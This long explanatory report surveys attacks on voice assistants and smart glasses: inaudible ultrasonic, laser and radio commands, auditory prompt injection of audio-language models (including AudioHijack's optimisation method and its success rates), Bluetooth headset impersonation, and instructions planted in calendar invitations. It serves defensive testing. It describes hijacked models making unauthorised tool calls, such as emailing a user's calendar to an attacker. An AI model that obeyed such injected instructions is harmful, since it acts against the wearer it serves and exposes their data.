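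The success rate fell sharply near the limit of the range. On a Google Home Mini, 39 of 40 commands worked at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. In a more realistic test, the team aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away, and the command worked through a closed double-glazed window. The attack required a clear line of sight, a telephoto lens and a target that stayed still.

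Some devices with several microphones accept a command from a laser aimed at just one of them, but newer products can be stricter. In *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) found that widening a single beam to cover several microphones no longer woke devices that combine their microphones' signals. In mainstream smart speakers, they write, more than half of the microphones have to pick up the command. They therefore aimed a separate laser at each microphone and timed the signals so that the command seemed to come from a plausible direction. They report success on 29 device models, including the iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y.

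### Radio waves

Electromagnetic injection sends the command as a strong radio signal. A wire in or attached to the device acts as an antenna, and the audio circuits recover the speech much as they do with ultrasound. The microphone doesn't need to pick up anything. Xia and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks includes a 2015 smartphone experiment by Kasmi and Esteves, which had a range of 1.2 metres and didn't need line of sight. It also includes a later version by the same researchers, in which the signal travels along a cable and reaches only as far as the cable does.

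Glasses have short internal wires and usually no cable attached while someone is wearing them, so they should pick up a command sent by radio signal more weakly than a phone with a cable attached. This is an inference from how antennas work, and a maker could check it in a radio test chamber.

### From a table to a head

Zhang, Xia, Sugawara, Ling and their colleagues did not test smart glasses, so applying their results to glasses is inference. The Apple Watch is the closest comparison, and its results suggest that a person standing beside the wearer with an ultrasonic loudspeaker is a more realistic threat than a video on a television across the room. But one product's result is a poor guide to another's, because much depends on the microphone and amplifier. Among iPhones, the attack distance for commands ranged from 4 to 175 centimetres.

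At 20 kilohertz the wavelength of sound is under 2 centimetres, so reflections from nearby surfaces can strengthen or cancel the tone over very small distances. A turn of the head might therefore interrupt a long command. Angle alone made little difference in tests. Xia and colleagues found that at least 95% of commands worked at each of 25 combinations of phone angles. Ling and colleagues measured a fall in the compliance score from 0.78 to 0.70 when the source was 90 degrees off to the side. Neither team tested with a head in the way, and a head blocks ultrasound much more than it blocks speech. A microphone on the far side of the frame would receive a much weaker tone. The copy of the speech would be weaker still, because its strength depends on the square of the tone's strength. On the Ray-Ban Meta, however, one of the microphones will often face the attacker.

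**Beamforming**, which combines the glasses' microphones to favour the wearer's mouth, works on the microphones' output, after the squared term has created the copy. It should therefore weaken a copy that arrives with the wrong pattern of timing and loudness across the frame, as it does other sound from the same direction. This may work less well when nearly all of the copy is in one microphone, because the pattern then resembles neither the wearer's speech nor an ordinary bystander's. The wake-word stage may also use fewer microphones than later stages to save power, so testers should measure the wake word and the command separately.

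Wind creates low-frequency noise in the microphones, which can mask the copied speech, and the glasses' noise reduction may also remove parts of it. NUIT's drop to 40% in 70-decibel noise suggests that the attack would be difficult on a street. It would be easier in a quiet office or on a train standing at a station, although the wearer is more likely to hear the reply there.

An attacker with a laser would have to keep the beam on a tiny microphone opening in a frame that moves with the wearer, and a visible spot on someone's face would attract attention. If the glasses accept a command only when several microphones pick it up, the attacker would need several beams, and would have to aim them from more than one position if the openings face different ways. Glasses lying by a window are a more plausible target, if they still respond to the wake word when nobody is wearing them. Testers should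 use a dummy head for laser experiments because the beam passes close to the eyes.

### Filters and detectors at the microphone

The low-pass filter in existing devices comes too late in the signal path to stop an ultrasonic command. A maker could instead use a microphone and amplifier with a smaller squared term. Xia and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus amplifier's output stayed proportional to the input up to about 115 decibels, compared with 73 decibels on the iPhone X, which explains why their attack failed on the 6 Plus. But the 6 Plus also handled quiet speech badly. When they played a soft voice at 40 decibels, it recognised the full command every time at 5 centimetres, half the time at 10 and never at 20, while the iPhone X and XR recognised it every time at 50 centimetres.

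A less sensitive microphone is more reasonable for glasses than for a phone across a room, because glasses sit so close to the wearer's mouth. It would probably pick up a normal voice, which is much louder than 40 decibels, but might miss the wearer's whispers.

Software can check a recording for traces of an ultrasonic attack. Zhang and colleagues proposed a classifier that separates genuine recordings from ultrasonic ones, but Xia and colleagues argue that an attacker can shape the signal to evade such detectors, as their own attack does. Their detector compares the audible speech with the sound above 16 kilohertz and rejects the recording if the speech closely matches the rise and fall of the high-frequency sound.

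The detector made no errors on 300 recordings made on an iPhone XR, 100 of them genuine. The researchers simulated its use on recordings because they couldn't change the software on commercial devices. They tested only one phone, with the genuine speaker 5 centimetres away. No errors in 100 genuine commands is statistically compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a wearer who gives 50 commands a day would have one or two refused.

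The detector also needs the high-frequency sound to still be in the recording. Ling and colleagues found that only one of the three recorders they examined, a Redmi Note 12 phone, preserved it. The iPhone 14 Pro and the separate microphone filtered it out, which left only the copied speech and nothing to compare it with. They conclude that this kind of detection is unreliable on ordinary devices. This is less of a problem for a maker of glasses, who chooses the components and can give the detector the signal before it is filtered.

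Glasses also have the advantage of several microphones. EarArray, a 2021 defence by some of the DolphinAttack researchers, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. A genuine voice reaches all the microphones on a device at similar strength, while an ultrasonic command is noticeably weaker at the microphones farther from its source. EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, a 2023 survey. Xia and colleagues object that such defences can't protect devices with a single microphone, but the Ray-Ban Meta has several. A wide frame with a head in the middle should make the differences between microphones larger. However, the wearer's own voice is also uneven across the frame, so a maker would have to retrain the detector on worn glasses. Checking that the wearer is speaking could catch ultrasonic,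 laser and radio commands.

A maker can defend against lasers by covering the chip in the microphone with opaque material. When Sugawara and colleagues did this, light on the chip no longer produced a signal, but light on the diaphragm still did. A barrier in front of the opening, or a sound channel with a bend in it, should keep light away from both. Shi and colleagues report that their separate beams overcame such barriers, and that light reflected inside an L-shaped channel still reached the microphone. Requiring the microphones to pick up matching signals made the attack harder by forcing them to use several lasers, but did not stop it.

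## Can recorded or background audio give instructions to the AI model?

If a wearer asks the assistant to summarize a talk, an instruction planted in the talk could hijack the request. Checking that the wearer is speaking wouldn't stop this, because the wearer did make the request and the planted instruction is in the audio that the assistant has to process. Researchers call this auditory prompt injection. Since 2025 they have demonstrated it on many audio-language models, using both plain speech and recordings altered in ways that listeners are unlikely to notice. Most of their tests fed audio files directly to a model, and none attacked smart glasses.

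### Why a model can mistake a recording for a request

A large language model (LLM) receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text or sound, and generates its response from the whole sequence. Developers can label the part that contains the user's request and train the model to give that part priority. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *New audio models from OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) calls this mixing of data and instructions "the cardinal sin of LLMs".

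When someone types a question about an uploaded recording, the question arrives as text and the recording as sound. On smart glasses, the wearer's question and other speech arrive as sound through the same microphones, sometimes at the same moment, so the model has to tell them apart by voice, acoustics and wording.

Plain speech in recorded or background audio can also give instructions to the AI model in glasses that first convert speech to text. Altered recordings, however, work by shifting the internal numbers of the model that processes the sound, so an attacker has to tailor them to that model.

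### Plain speech

In March 2025 Willison, a software developer, predicted that somebody would soon demonstrate this flaw in the new audio models. In July he demonstrated it himself with Voxtral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, and posted the results on GitHub (simonw, 2025). He gave the model a clip whose file name describes it as a request for a pelican joke, along with written instructions to transcribe the clip and not follow any instructions in it. The model replied with a pelican joke. When he also asked for the answer in French, it told a different one in French. These two runs on one clip show that the failure can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

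Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, measured how often this happens with five models. In the test closest to the planted sentence, a synthetic voice read out a research paper's abstract, and the user typed a question about it. The researchers then added a second question to the audio and counted how often each model ignored it. That rate differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least robust models. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal was among the most robust, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was among the least.

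The ranking changed with the type of attack. GPT-4o-audio scored almost perfectly when the injected speech contained biased remarks instead of an instruction. Warnings in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had mixed effects. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to hijack, while models with stronger safety training tended to resist. Five models are too few to establish either pattern, but the first is plausible because a model trained to follow instructions may also follow those in a recording.

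Planted speech can also make the model answer wrongly without giving it any instruction. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) inserted synthetic speech describing events that had not happened and asked misleading questions about absent sounds. Across both kinds of test, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time on Audio Flamingo 3 and 80% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Further training on 120,000 question-and-answer pairs cut the success rates by up to 49%. On smart glasses, an attack like this might put a false statement into a meeting summary that the wearer later relies on.

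Some research on ordinary conversation is also useful here. *Still Between Us?* (2026), a benchmark of third parties interrupting a voice assistant's user, includes a test of whether a model detects a change of voice in real recordings. *WearVox* (Lin et al., 2026), a benchmark for wearables, found that giving a model the sound from several microphones helped it separate speech meant for the device from background speech. The background speakers in such a benchmark aren't trying to fool the device, so an attacker who addresses the assistant directly may be more likely to fool it.

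AI models don't always follow instructions that an attacker adds in plain speech. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes a case in which a user asked GPT-4o-Audio how many stars there are in the solar system, and an attacker added a hostile spoken instruction. The model ignored the instruction and answered correctly. After the researchers altered the added audio, the model ignored the user's question and gave the response the attacker wanted.

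### How AudioHijack alters a recording

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, developed AudioHijack, the most thoroughly tested method for altering recordings in this way. Their attacker is a third party who can change a recording, such as an online video, a song or one participant's audio in a meeting, before it reaches the assistant. The attacker can't see or change what the user asks, but has a copy of the model, including its internal parameters. This is realistic for the many models that developers publish.

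The attacker first chooses a response, such as the opening of a tool call. Software then makes thousands of small changes to the recording, each time calculating which change would make the model more likely to produce that response. Once the model has begun to generate a tool call, it tends to complete it as if the user had asked for it. The recording therefore doesn't need to contain any spoken instruction. The software minimises a sum of three terms:

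L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

L₁ is large when the chosen response is unlikely, L₂ when the recording has changed too noticeably, and L₃ when the model gives the recording too little weight compared with the rest of its input. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

The third term is needed because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. As a model generates each token, it assigns a weight, called attention, to every earlier token. Chen and colleagues found that attacks failed when the user's words drew attention away from the altered recording. They therefore rewarded changes that drew attention to the recording, and prepared each recording against 100 different user requests. On Voxtral Mini, recordings prepared against many requests produced the intended misbehaviour in more than 77% of trials with new requests, compared with 18% to 65% for recordings prepared against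 a single pair of requests.

Some models are harder to attack because they round each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the recording then often has no effect on the model's input, so the attack software can't calculate how to adjust the recording. The researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation during this calculation. This worked on models with more than 16,000 entries, but less well on SpeechGPT, which has 1,000.

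The software hides the changes by filtering each short stretch of the recording with an adjustable echo, rather than by adding noise. The echo starts as that of a real room and stays close to it, so the result resembles the same recording made in a room with some reverberation. Music hides the changes best because it often has reverberation already. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard computed estimate of speech quality, which has a maximum of about 4.5, while the better of two methods that add noise scored 2.23.

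This evidence of stealth has two weaknesses. The researchers compared each altered recording with a reverberated copy of the original instead of the original itself, and they did not test the recordings on human listeners. Before the work was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CyberInsider covered it under the misleading headline *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. People can hear the recording, and only the alteration is supposed to escape notice.

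### How often AudioHijack worked

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- failing to process the audio
- refusing a harmless request
- giving false information
- passing on a phishing link
- adopting a different persona
- making a tool call that the user had not requested

They report two success rates. The prompt injection success rate is the share of trials in which the chosen response appeared word for word. The behaviour match success rate is the share in which the intended misbehaviour happened. For the first five kinds, three commercial AI models judged each response, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. For tool calls, the rate is a product:

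behaviour match success rate = Pᵢ × Pₛ × Pₑ

Pᵢ is the share of trials in which the model called a tool. Pₛ is the share of those calls that had correct syntax, and Pₑ is the share of calls with correct syntax that ran the right function with the right details.

The abstract's average success rates of 79% to 96% come from trials with user requests that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the recordings. Excluding tool calls, the behaviour match success rate averaged 84% to 94%, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. The attacks worked with both typed and spoken requests, but results varied more with spoken ones, the kind smart glasses receive. Each set of 100 trials used one altered recording, so the percentages are a better measure of how well one recording works across different requests than of how often a new recording would work.

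The team tested unauthorised tool calls on the three models that support them. When the target was a web search written in the tool's own format, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Ultravox, 92% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 96% on Voxtral Mini. The most harmful target required two calls, one to look up the user's calendar and one to email the entries to the attacker. This worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Phi-4-Multimodal had resisted plain speech in Hou and colleagues' test, so its result here also shows that such resistance does not protect a model from altered audio.

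An attacker needs to alter only part of a recording. On Google's small Gemma-3n model, the team altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to make the model fail to process the audio. The success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one, but altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. Preparation took about half an hour to two hours on two graphics processors. An attacker could therefore realistically prepare a podcast episode this way, provided the listener's assistant runs a model the attacker can copy.

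### From open models to commercial agents

A glasses maker may keep its model private, so it matters whether a recording prepared on one model works on another. Chen and colleagues tested this on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. They sent the recordings through the companies' programming interfaces, using 50 successful attacks for each kind of misbehaviour. The table gives the behaviour match success rates.

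| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to process the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Giving false information | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Passing on a phishing link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Adopting a different persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Making an unauthorised tool call | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

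The first two columns are easier tests than the word "commercial" suggests, because the researchers prepared the recordings on open versions of the same models. Only Voxtral Small is a different model from those used to prepare the recordings, and it shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini. The rates are also higher than an attacker should expect from new recordings, because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on its own copies of the models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still transfer poorly between model families.

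The shared encoder may explain why the attacks worked on Voxtral Small. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio with access to its encoder but not to the language model behind it. They report consistently high success with one alteration that works across different recordings and speakers. A product that combines a public encoder with a private language model may therefore still be vulnerable. Testers should find out which encoder a product uses before they conclude that attackers can't manipulate its model.

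### Can a model detect the attack?

Chen and colleagues first tried warning the model that recordings might contain hidden instructions and giving it examples of a normal and a hijacked response. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points.

Next, the researchers asked the model to check whether its own response matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. At that rate, a wearer who makes 50 harmless requests a day would get about two false alarms. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or fail to process the audio, because those responses look like ordinary failures.

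Two other detectors looked for signs that a response depended on fragile details of the recording. One hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. When set to miss attacks and raise false alarms at equal rates, it had error rates between 21% and 36%. The other distorted the recording slightly, for example by filtering it, and did little better than chance.

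AudioHijack works by making the model give the recording unusually high attention compared with the user's request, and the most effective detector was a simple classifier that learned this pattern. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. When the attacker knew about the detector and put less emphasis on attracting attention, it caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. This change lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

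The 98% would also be much lower in daily use. Almost every recording that a wearer plays is harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless recordings could produce more false alarms than correct detections. The detector also has to read the model's attention weights. A company that runs its own model can do this, but an app developer who uses another company's model through an API usually can't.

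### What a room does to an altered recording

Chen and colleagues did not test integrated devices such as phones or smart speakers. On smart glasses, an altered podcast would often have to travel from a loudspeaker to the microphones, and the recording changes on the way. A simple model of what the microphone receives is

r(t) = (x ∗ h)(t) + n(t)

where x is the sound that the loudspeaker plays and n is other noise. The function h describes the echoes of the room, and the operation ∗ adds up delayed, weaker copies of x. An attacker who has tuned x for a file doesn't know h or n, and the small changes that steer the model may not survive them. AudioHijack's disguise doesn't solve this. Its filter imitates an echo so that people don't notice the changes, and a real room then adds a second echo on top.

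Earlier attacks on speech recognisers faced the same difficulty. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner showed how to alter a recording so that speech-to-text software produces a sentence of the attacker's choice. Later researchers hid the changes beneath louder sounds, but Chen and colleagues note that simple filters easily remove such changes. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) describes physical attacks on commercial speech recognition products. Liu, Li and colleagues reviewed this older work in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), their study of what happens when the user is talking. They concluded that the older work usually assumes a quiet room and a silent device, and that a user who talks at the same time disrupts the precise changes it depends on.

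Attackers can prepare audio for playback in a room by simulating the room's effects on the sound. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, created noise that made Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase, or the phrase followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. When the model received the noise as a file, with no other input, it output the target sentence in every trial. It did not have to delete or send anything for a trial to count as a success. For the over-the-air tests, the researchers shifted the noise in time, added other sounds and masked parts of it while optimising it, to make it work under many conditions. They report that the noise could then manipulate the model when played from a loudspeaker. They still needed full access to the model to create the noise.

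### Injected speech while the user is talking

Liu and colleagues' attack needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker plays a spoken command while the user is talking to the assistant, and disguises it so that people don't notice or understand it. The researchers used ten kinds of disguise, including a foreign language, a dialect, faster speech, and distortion that makes the words resemble noise. They also worded the commands as system notices or new tasks.

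In digital tests on 11 models, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. The table shows five of the ten kinds of attack, with and without the researchers' defence.

| Injected speech | Average success | Average success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Speech made to resemble noise | 49% | 6% |
| Faster speech | 42% | 20% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

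Commands hidden in ultrasound had the highest score, 82%, but that figure is a poor guide to real devices because the test audio was mixed digitally and never passed through a microphone.

Foreign-language speech is a more practical threat to smart glasses because it needs no special equipment. A passenger may take it for an announcement or somebody's phone call. If the wearer has live translation switched on, the assistant is meant to process that speech.

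The attacks hijacked Gemini 3 Pro most often, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so part of Flash-Lite's apparent resistance is probably a failure to understand speech. The attacks also interfered with users' own requests. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 41% of them under attack, which means many users would notice that something had gone wrong.

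The researchers then played the sound aloud. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when it was straight in front to 28% at 90 degrees to the side. They also tried foreign-language speech on three other models at two, three, four and five metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. The paper presents these 12 tests as individual cases, so they don't give a success rate for any distance.

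The researchers also attacked a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps. They played hidden commands while 20 volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, asked the assistant to check the weather and plan a route. The ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers noticed the foreign-language and dialect commands more easily but often didn't understand them.

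In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location through a map app and texted the link to the attacker. The command was ultrasonic, so the attack first exploited the microphone, as DolphinAttack did, and then a model that accepted a second task in the middle of the user's request. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, so it is unclear how much noise the attack can tolerate. Liu and colleagues list AI glasses among the devices that still need testing.

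Their defence separates the sound into two tracks and blocks the request if the second voice differs from the first and says something meaningful. It doesn't need a recording of the owner's voice in advance, but an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice may get past it. The researchers also tested the defence on harmless requests with recorded background noise added. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of them with noise from a station, street, bus or park, 14% with cafeteria noise, and 35% with noise from a meeting.

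Smart glasses have to work in places like these, and a defence that blocks every voice except the wearer's would also disable live translation. The assistant could instead translate or summarise what other voices say but refuse to make tool calls based on it. To do this, it would need a reliable way to tell which words came from the wearer.

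## Can an attacker bypass the microphone?

A phone's assistant receives digital audio from the wearer's device over Bluetooth, and the phone treats that audio as the wearer's speech. An attacker who poses as the device could send a command without making any sound near the wearer. Researchers have posed as a pair of headphones and made a phone place a call, but they did not test smart glasses. An attacker can also bypass the microphone through messages and calendar entries, because the assistant reads text that other people wrote.

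### How a phone recognises an accessory

When an owner pairs glasses or earbuds with a phone, the two devices agree on a secret number, the link key, and each stores a copy. To agree on the key, each device sends the other a public value, then combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same key, and an eavesdropper who records the exchange can't work it out.

The exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end. An attacker between the two devices could pair with each of them separately and relay the traffic. As Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues explain in *One Tap to Hijack Them All*, Bluetooth can prevent this by having both devices display a six-digit number calculated from the exchanged values, which the owner checks for a match. Earbuds and most smart glasses have no screen, so they often use a mode called Just Works, which skips the comparison and doesn't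 protect against this attack.

After pairing, the devices reconnect automatically whenever they are in range. To verify identity, the phone checks only the link key, which identifies the device but not the person speaking.

### What a phone lets a headset do

Bluetooth's Hands-Free Profile lets a phone use an accessory as its microphone and loudspeaker. The accessory can also control the phone. According to the slides for *Headphone Jacking*, presented at the TROOPERS security conference in 2025, an accessory can dial, answer and end calls, request the phone's own number, and start Gemini, Google Assistant or Siri. This is how a button on a pair of earbuds can start the assistant.

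If an attacker's laptop impersonates the wearer's headset, it can start the assistant on the phone and send a recording or synthetic voice as microphone sound, such as a request to message Ana. The phone cannot tell that the sound didn't come from the headset's microphone. The assistant's spoken reply would probably go to the laptop too, so the attacker could answer a request for confirmation.

This route also avoids some of the defences against attacks through the air. In the 2017 DolphinAttack tests, Siri checked the owner's voice only on the wake word, and a headset can start the assistant without it. A check in the glasses that the wearer is speaking wouldn't help either, because the laptop wouldn't run it. The maker could prevent this by having the glasses sign the result of the check with a key other than the link key, and having the phone refuse commands without a valid signature.

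On Meta's glasses, "Hey Meta" starts Meta's assistant, which works through the Meta AI app. Posing as a headset would give an attacker access to the phone's built-in assistant, but not necessarily to Meta's.

### The Airoha flaws: stealing the key from the headphones

An attacker who wants to pose as a headset needs its link key. In June 2025, the German security company ERNW announced a way to get this key in *Security Advisory* (2025), a post on its blog, Insinuator. The weakness was in Bluetooth chips and software from Airoha, a major supplier to headphone makers. Many products with these chips contain a protocol called RACE, which is meant for tasks such as factory debugging and can read and write the device's memory. The products let any Bluetooth device in range use RACE without pairing.

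ERNW published the technical details in December 2025 in Insinuator's *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*. The attacker connects to the headphones, usually without the owner noticing, and copies part of their memory, including a table of paired phones and their link keys. The attacker's computer then connects to the phone using the headphones' Bluetooth address and the stolen key, and the attacker no longer needs the headphones.

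The table separates what the two posts report as done from what they describe as possible.

| Attack | Status |
|---|---|
| Listening through the headphones' microphone | Demonstrated |
| Reading which track is playing | Demonstrated |
| Stealing the link key, posing as the headphones and making the phone call a chosen number | Demonstrated |
| Listening to sounds near the phone through that call | Demonstrated "under the right conditions" |
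| Starting the phone's assistant and giving it commands | Described as possible, with no test reported |
| Spreading automatically from one pair of headphones to another | Described as possible |

Starting the assistant is the attack that matters most for voice commands. It is very likely to work, because the phone obeyed the impostor's request for a call, and the request to start an assistant belongs to the same profile. The phone's settings then determine what the assistant does. According to Insinuator, Siri is available on a locked iPhone by default and can send texts and make calls, but won't reveal locations or notes. An attacker could therefore try to message Ana while the locked iPhone was in the wearer's pocket.

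ERNW also announced that its talk at 39C3, a hacker congress in December 2025, would show how to take over a victim's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts. Controlling the victim's calls may be enough, since some services read out a verification code by phone.

The attacker has to be within about 10 metres and needs considerable skill. Recording through the headphones' microphone usually interrupts playback, so the owner may notice. ERNW considers the attack worthwhile mainly against people such as journalists and diplomats, and advises them to use wired headphones.

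The researchers confirmed flaws in 29 products, none of them smart glasses. The products included earbuds, headphones and loudspeakers from Sony, Bose, JBL, Marshall and Jabra. Not every product had all the flaws. Jabra's Elite 8 Active earbuds refused unpaired connections over Bluetooth Classic, the version that carries the audio, while Bose's QuietComfort Earbuds refused them only some of the time.

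A glasses maker can check its chips against GCVE's *CVE-2025-20700* (2025), a vulnerability record that lists the affected Airoha series and software versions. It may first have to ask its suppliers which chips its products contain. ERNW found that some manufacturers didn't know their products contained an Airoha chip, because they had outsourced the Bluetooth module.

Airoha first replied two months after ERNW reported the flaws. A week later, on 4 June 2025, it sent manufacturers corrected software. Each manufacturer then had to build and release its own update. By December, ERNW knew of security updates from Jabra, Marshall and Beyerdynamic. Most manufacturers have since issued fixes, according to VSquare.

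An update stops attackers from reading the key, but a key they have already stolen still works until the owner deletes the pairing on the phone and pairs again. ERNW also recommends deleting old, unused pairings, since each one has a key that somebody could steal.

### The Fast Pair flaws: taking the phone's place

In January 2026, Duttagupta and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium published WhisperPair, a group of attacks in which the attacker poses as a new phone and takes over the accessory.

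The attacks exploit Google Fast Pair, which lets an owner pair an accessory with one tap. An accessory should accept an unfamiliar phone only while it is in pairing mode, which the owner usually switches on with a button. But it has to receive requests at other times so that phones already linked to the owner's account can connect. Only requests from unfamiliar phones contain a public key, so the accessory's software is supposed to ignore any request with one unless pairing mode is on, but many manufacturers left this check out.

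Duttagupta and colleagues tested 25 earbuds, headphones and speakers from 16 manufacturers, using a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They hijacked 17 of them from 14 metres away, without touching the accessory or needing its owner to do anything. They ran the attack five times on each vulnerable model, and the average time per model ranged from about 7 to 39 seconds, with a median of 10. They could use the microphone on every hijacked model that had one.

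The vulnerable models included Google's own Pixel Buds Pro 2 and Sony's flagship WH-1000XM6 headphones. The Jabra Elite 8 Active was also vulnerable, although it had resisted unpaired audio connections in ERNW's tests, so a product that passes one pairing test can fail another.

WhisperPair gives the attacker control of the accessory but not of the owner's phone. The attacker can't use it to inject a command directly into the owner's assistant, but can play sound into the owner's ears. Duttagupta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could interrupt a call with a voice telling the victim to approve a sign-in request, though they don't report trying it. With open-ear glasses, a wake word played through the speakers might also reach the glasses' own microphones, but this would work only if the glasses still sent commands to the wearer's phone during the hijack. Some of the accessories could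 stay connected to the victim and the attacker at once.

The flaw also affects iPhone users, because Fast Pair is built into the accessory and the owner can't turn it off. If an accessory supports Google's Find Hub location network and has never been paired with an Android phone, an attacker can register it to their own account and track its owner.

All 17 products had passed Google's certification, which includes a validation app and tests at an approved laboratory. Those tests didn't check whether an accessory refused a pairing request outside pairing mode. Owners wouldn't notice in normal use that an accessory lacked this protection, because legitimate phones connect just as well without it. Google told the researchers that it has since updated the app and the certification tests.

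Duttagupta and colleagues also propose a change that would make the check harder to forget. In simplified form, Fast Pair now derives the key K that protects the pairing messages from a shared secret z. Their design, IntentPair, adds two more inputs:

Fast Pair: K = H(z)

IntentPair: K = H(z, I, T)

H is a function that turns its inputs into a key, and T is a record of the messages exchanged so far. I is a random number that the accessory creates when it enters pairing mode and erases afterwards. Outside pairing mode there is no I, so an unfamiliar phone and the accessory can't arrive at the same key, even if a programmer forgot the check. If a manufacturer failed to erase I, the weakness would return. The paper gives a mathematical proof for the design but reports no tests on real accessories.

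For existing products, the only fix is a firmware update from the accessory's manufacturer. The researchers reported the flaw to Google in August 2025. Google rated it critical, and the researchers agreed to wait 150 days before publishing so that Google could work with manufacturers on updates. According to the researchers' WhisperPair website, many manufacturers have released updates, but some products may still lack one. TechSpot notes that most owners never install the companion app or update their audio accessories. Smart glasses may be updated more often, because wearers need the app for many functions. Neither ERNW nor the KU Leuven team tested glasses, so testers need to find out which Bluetooth chip a model uses and whether it supports Fast Pair.

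### What students found on the Ray-Ban Meta link

Xu and Elguindi (2025), two students at the Technical University of Denmark, tried to extract audio or video from the Ray-Ban Meta without the companion app and to trigger actions such as pausing music. Their paper, *Reverse-Engineering Ray-Ban Metas*, is a final report for a network security course and was not peer-reviewed.

They decompiled Meta's Android app (turned the finished program back into readable code) to identify the data channels that the glasses offer over Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power version of Bluetooth. They then wrote a short program that read from each channel without Meta's app. The firmware version was readable and matched the one in the app, but the other values were encrypted. They also confirmed that the glasses set up their own Wi-Fi network and web server to transfer photos.

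The attack planned in the report would put a small radio board between the phone and the glasses. The board would imitate each device to the other and record the commands that passed through. The report calls reliance on Just Works pairing the most critical weakness, but lists the attack only as attempted. It describes no intercepted commands, extracted audio or video, or actions triggered on the glasses.

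The attack also may not work on glasses already in use, because the phone and the glasses share a link key, and an imitation without that key should fail the phone's check. The attacker would have a better chance during first-time pairing, or if they got the wearer to pair again. Even then, the encrypted values suggest that Meta protects at least some data separately from the Bluetooth link, so an attacker in the middle might only be able to pass that data along, not read or change it.

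The report also describes forcing the phone off the glasses' Wi-Fi network as demonstrated, but gives no measurements. This attack would interrupt a photo transfer or live video, not inject a command. The project shows that outsiders can read the firmware version, which could help an attacker find glasses with a known flaw, but it is too limited to show whether outsiders can control the glasses.

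### Instructions in messages and calendar entries

An attacker may not need to be near the wearer. When a wearer asks an assistant what is on today's calendar, software fetches the entries and passes their text to the language model. Anyone who can send the wearer an invitation can choose its title and description, so an attacker can put an instruction there. The model can mistake that instruction for part of the wearer's request, as it can with instructions hidden in sound.

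Text carries an attack more reliably than sound because it reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, with no loudspeaker, room or background noise in between. As with planted speech, checking that the wearer is speaking doesn't help.

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations instead of the microphone. They put instructions in the invitations and then asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini followed the instructions, and in different demonstrations it deleted calendar entries, started a video call, and operated lights, windows and a boiler in a connected home. Some instructions told Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", so the action came later in the conversation and seemed unconnected to the calendar. Google added protections after the researchers reported the attacks.

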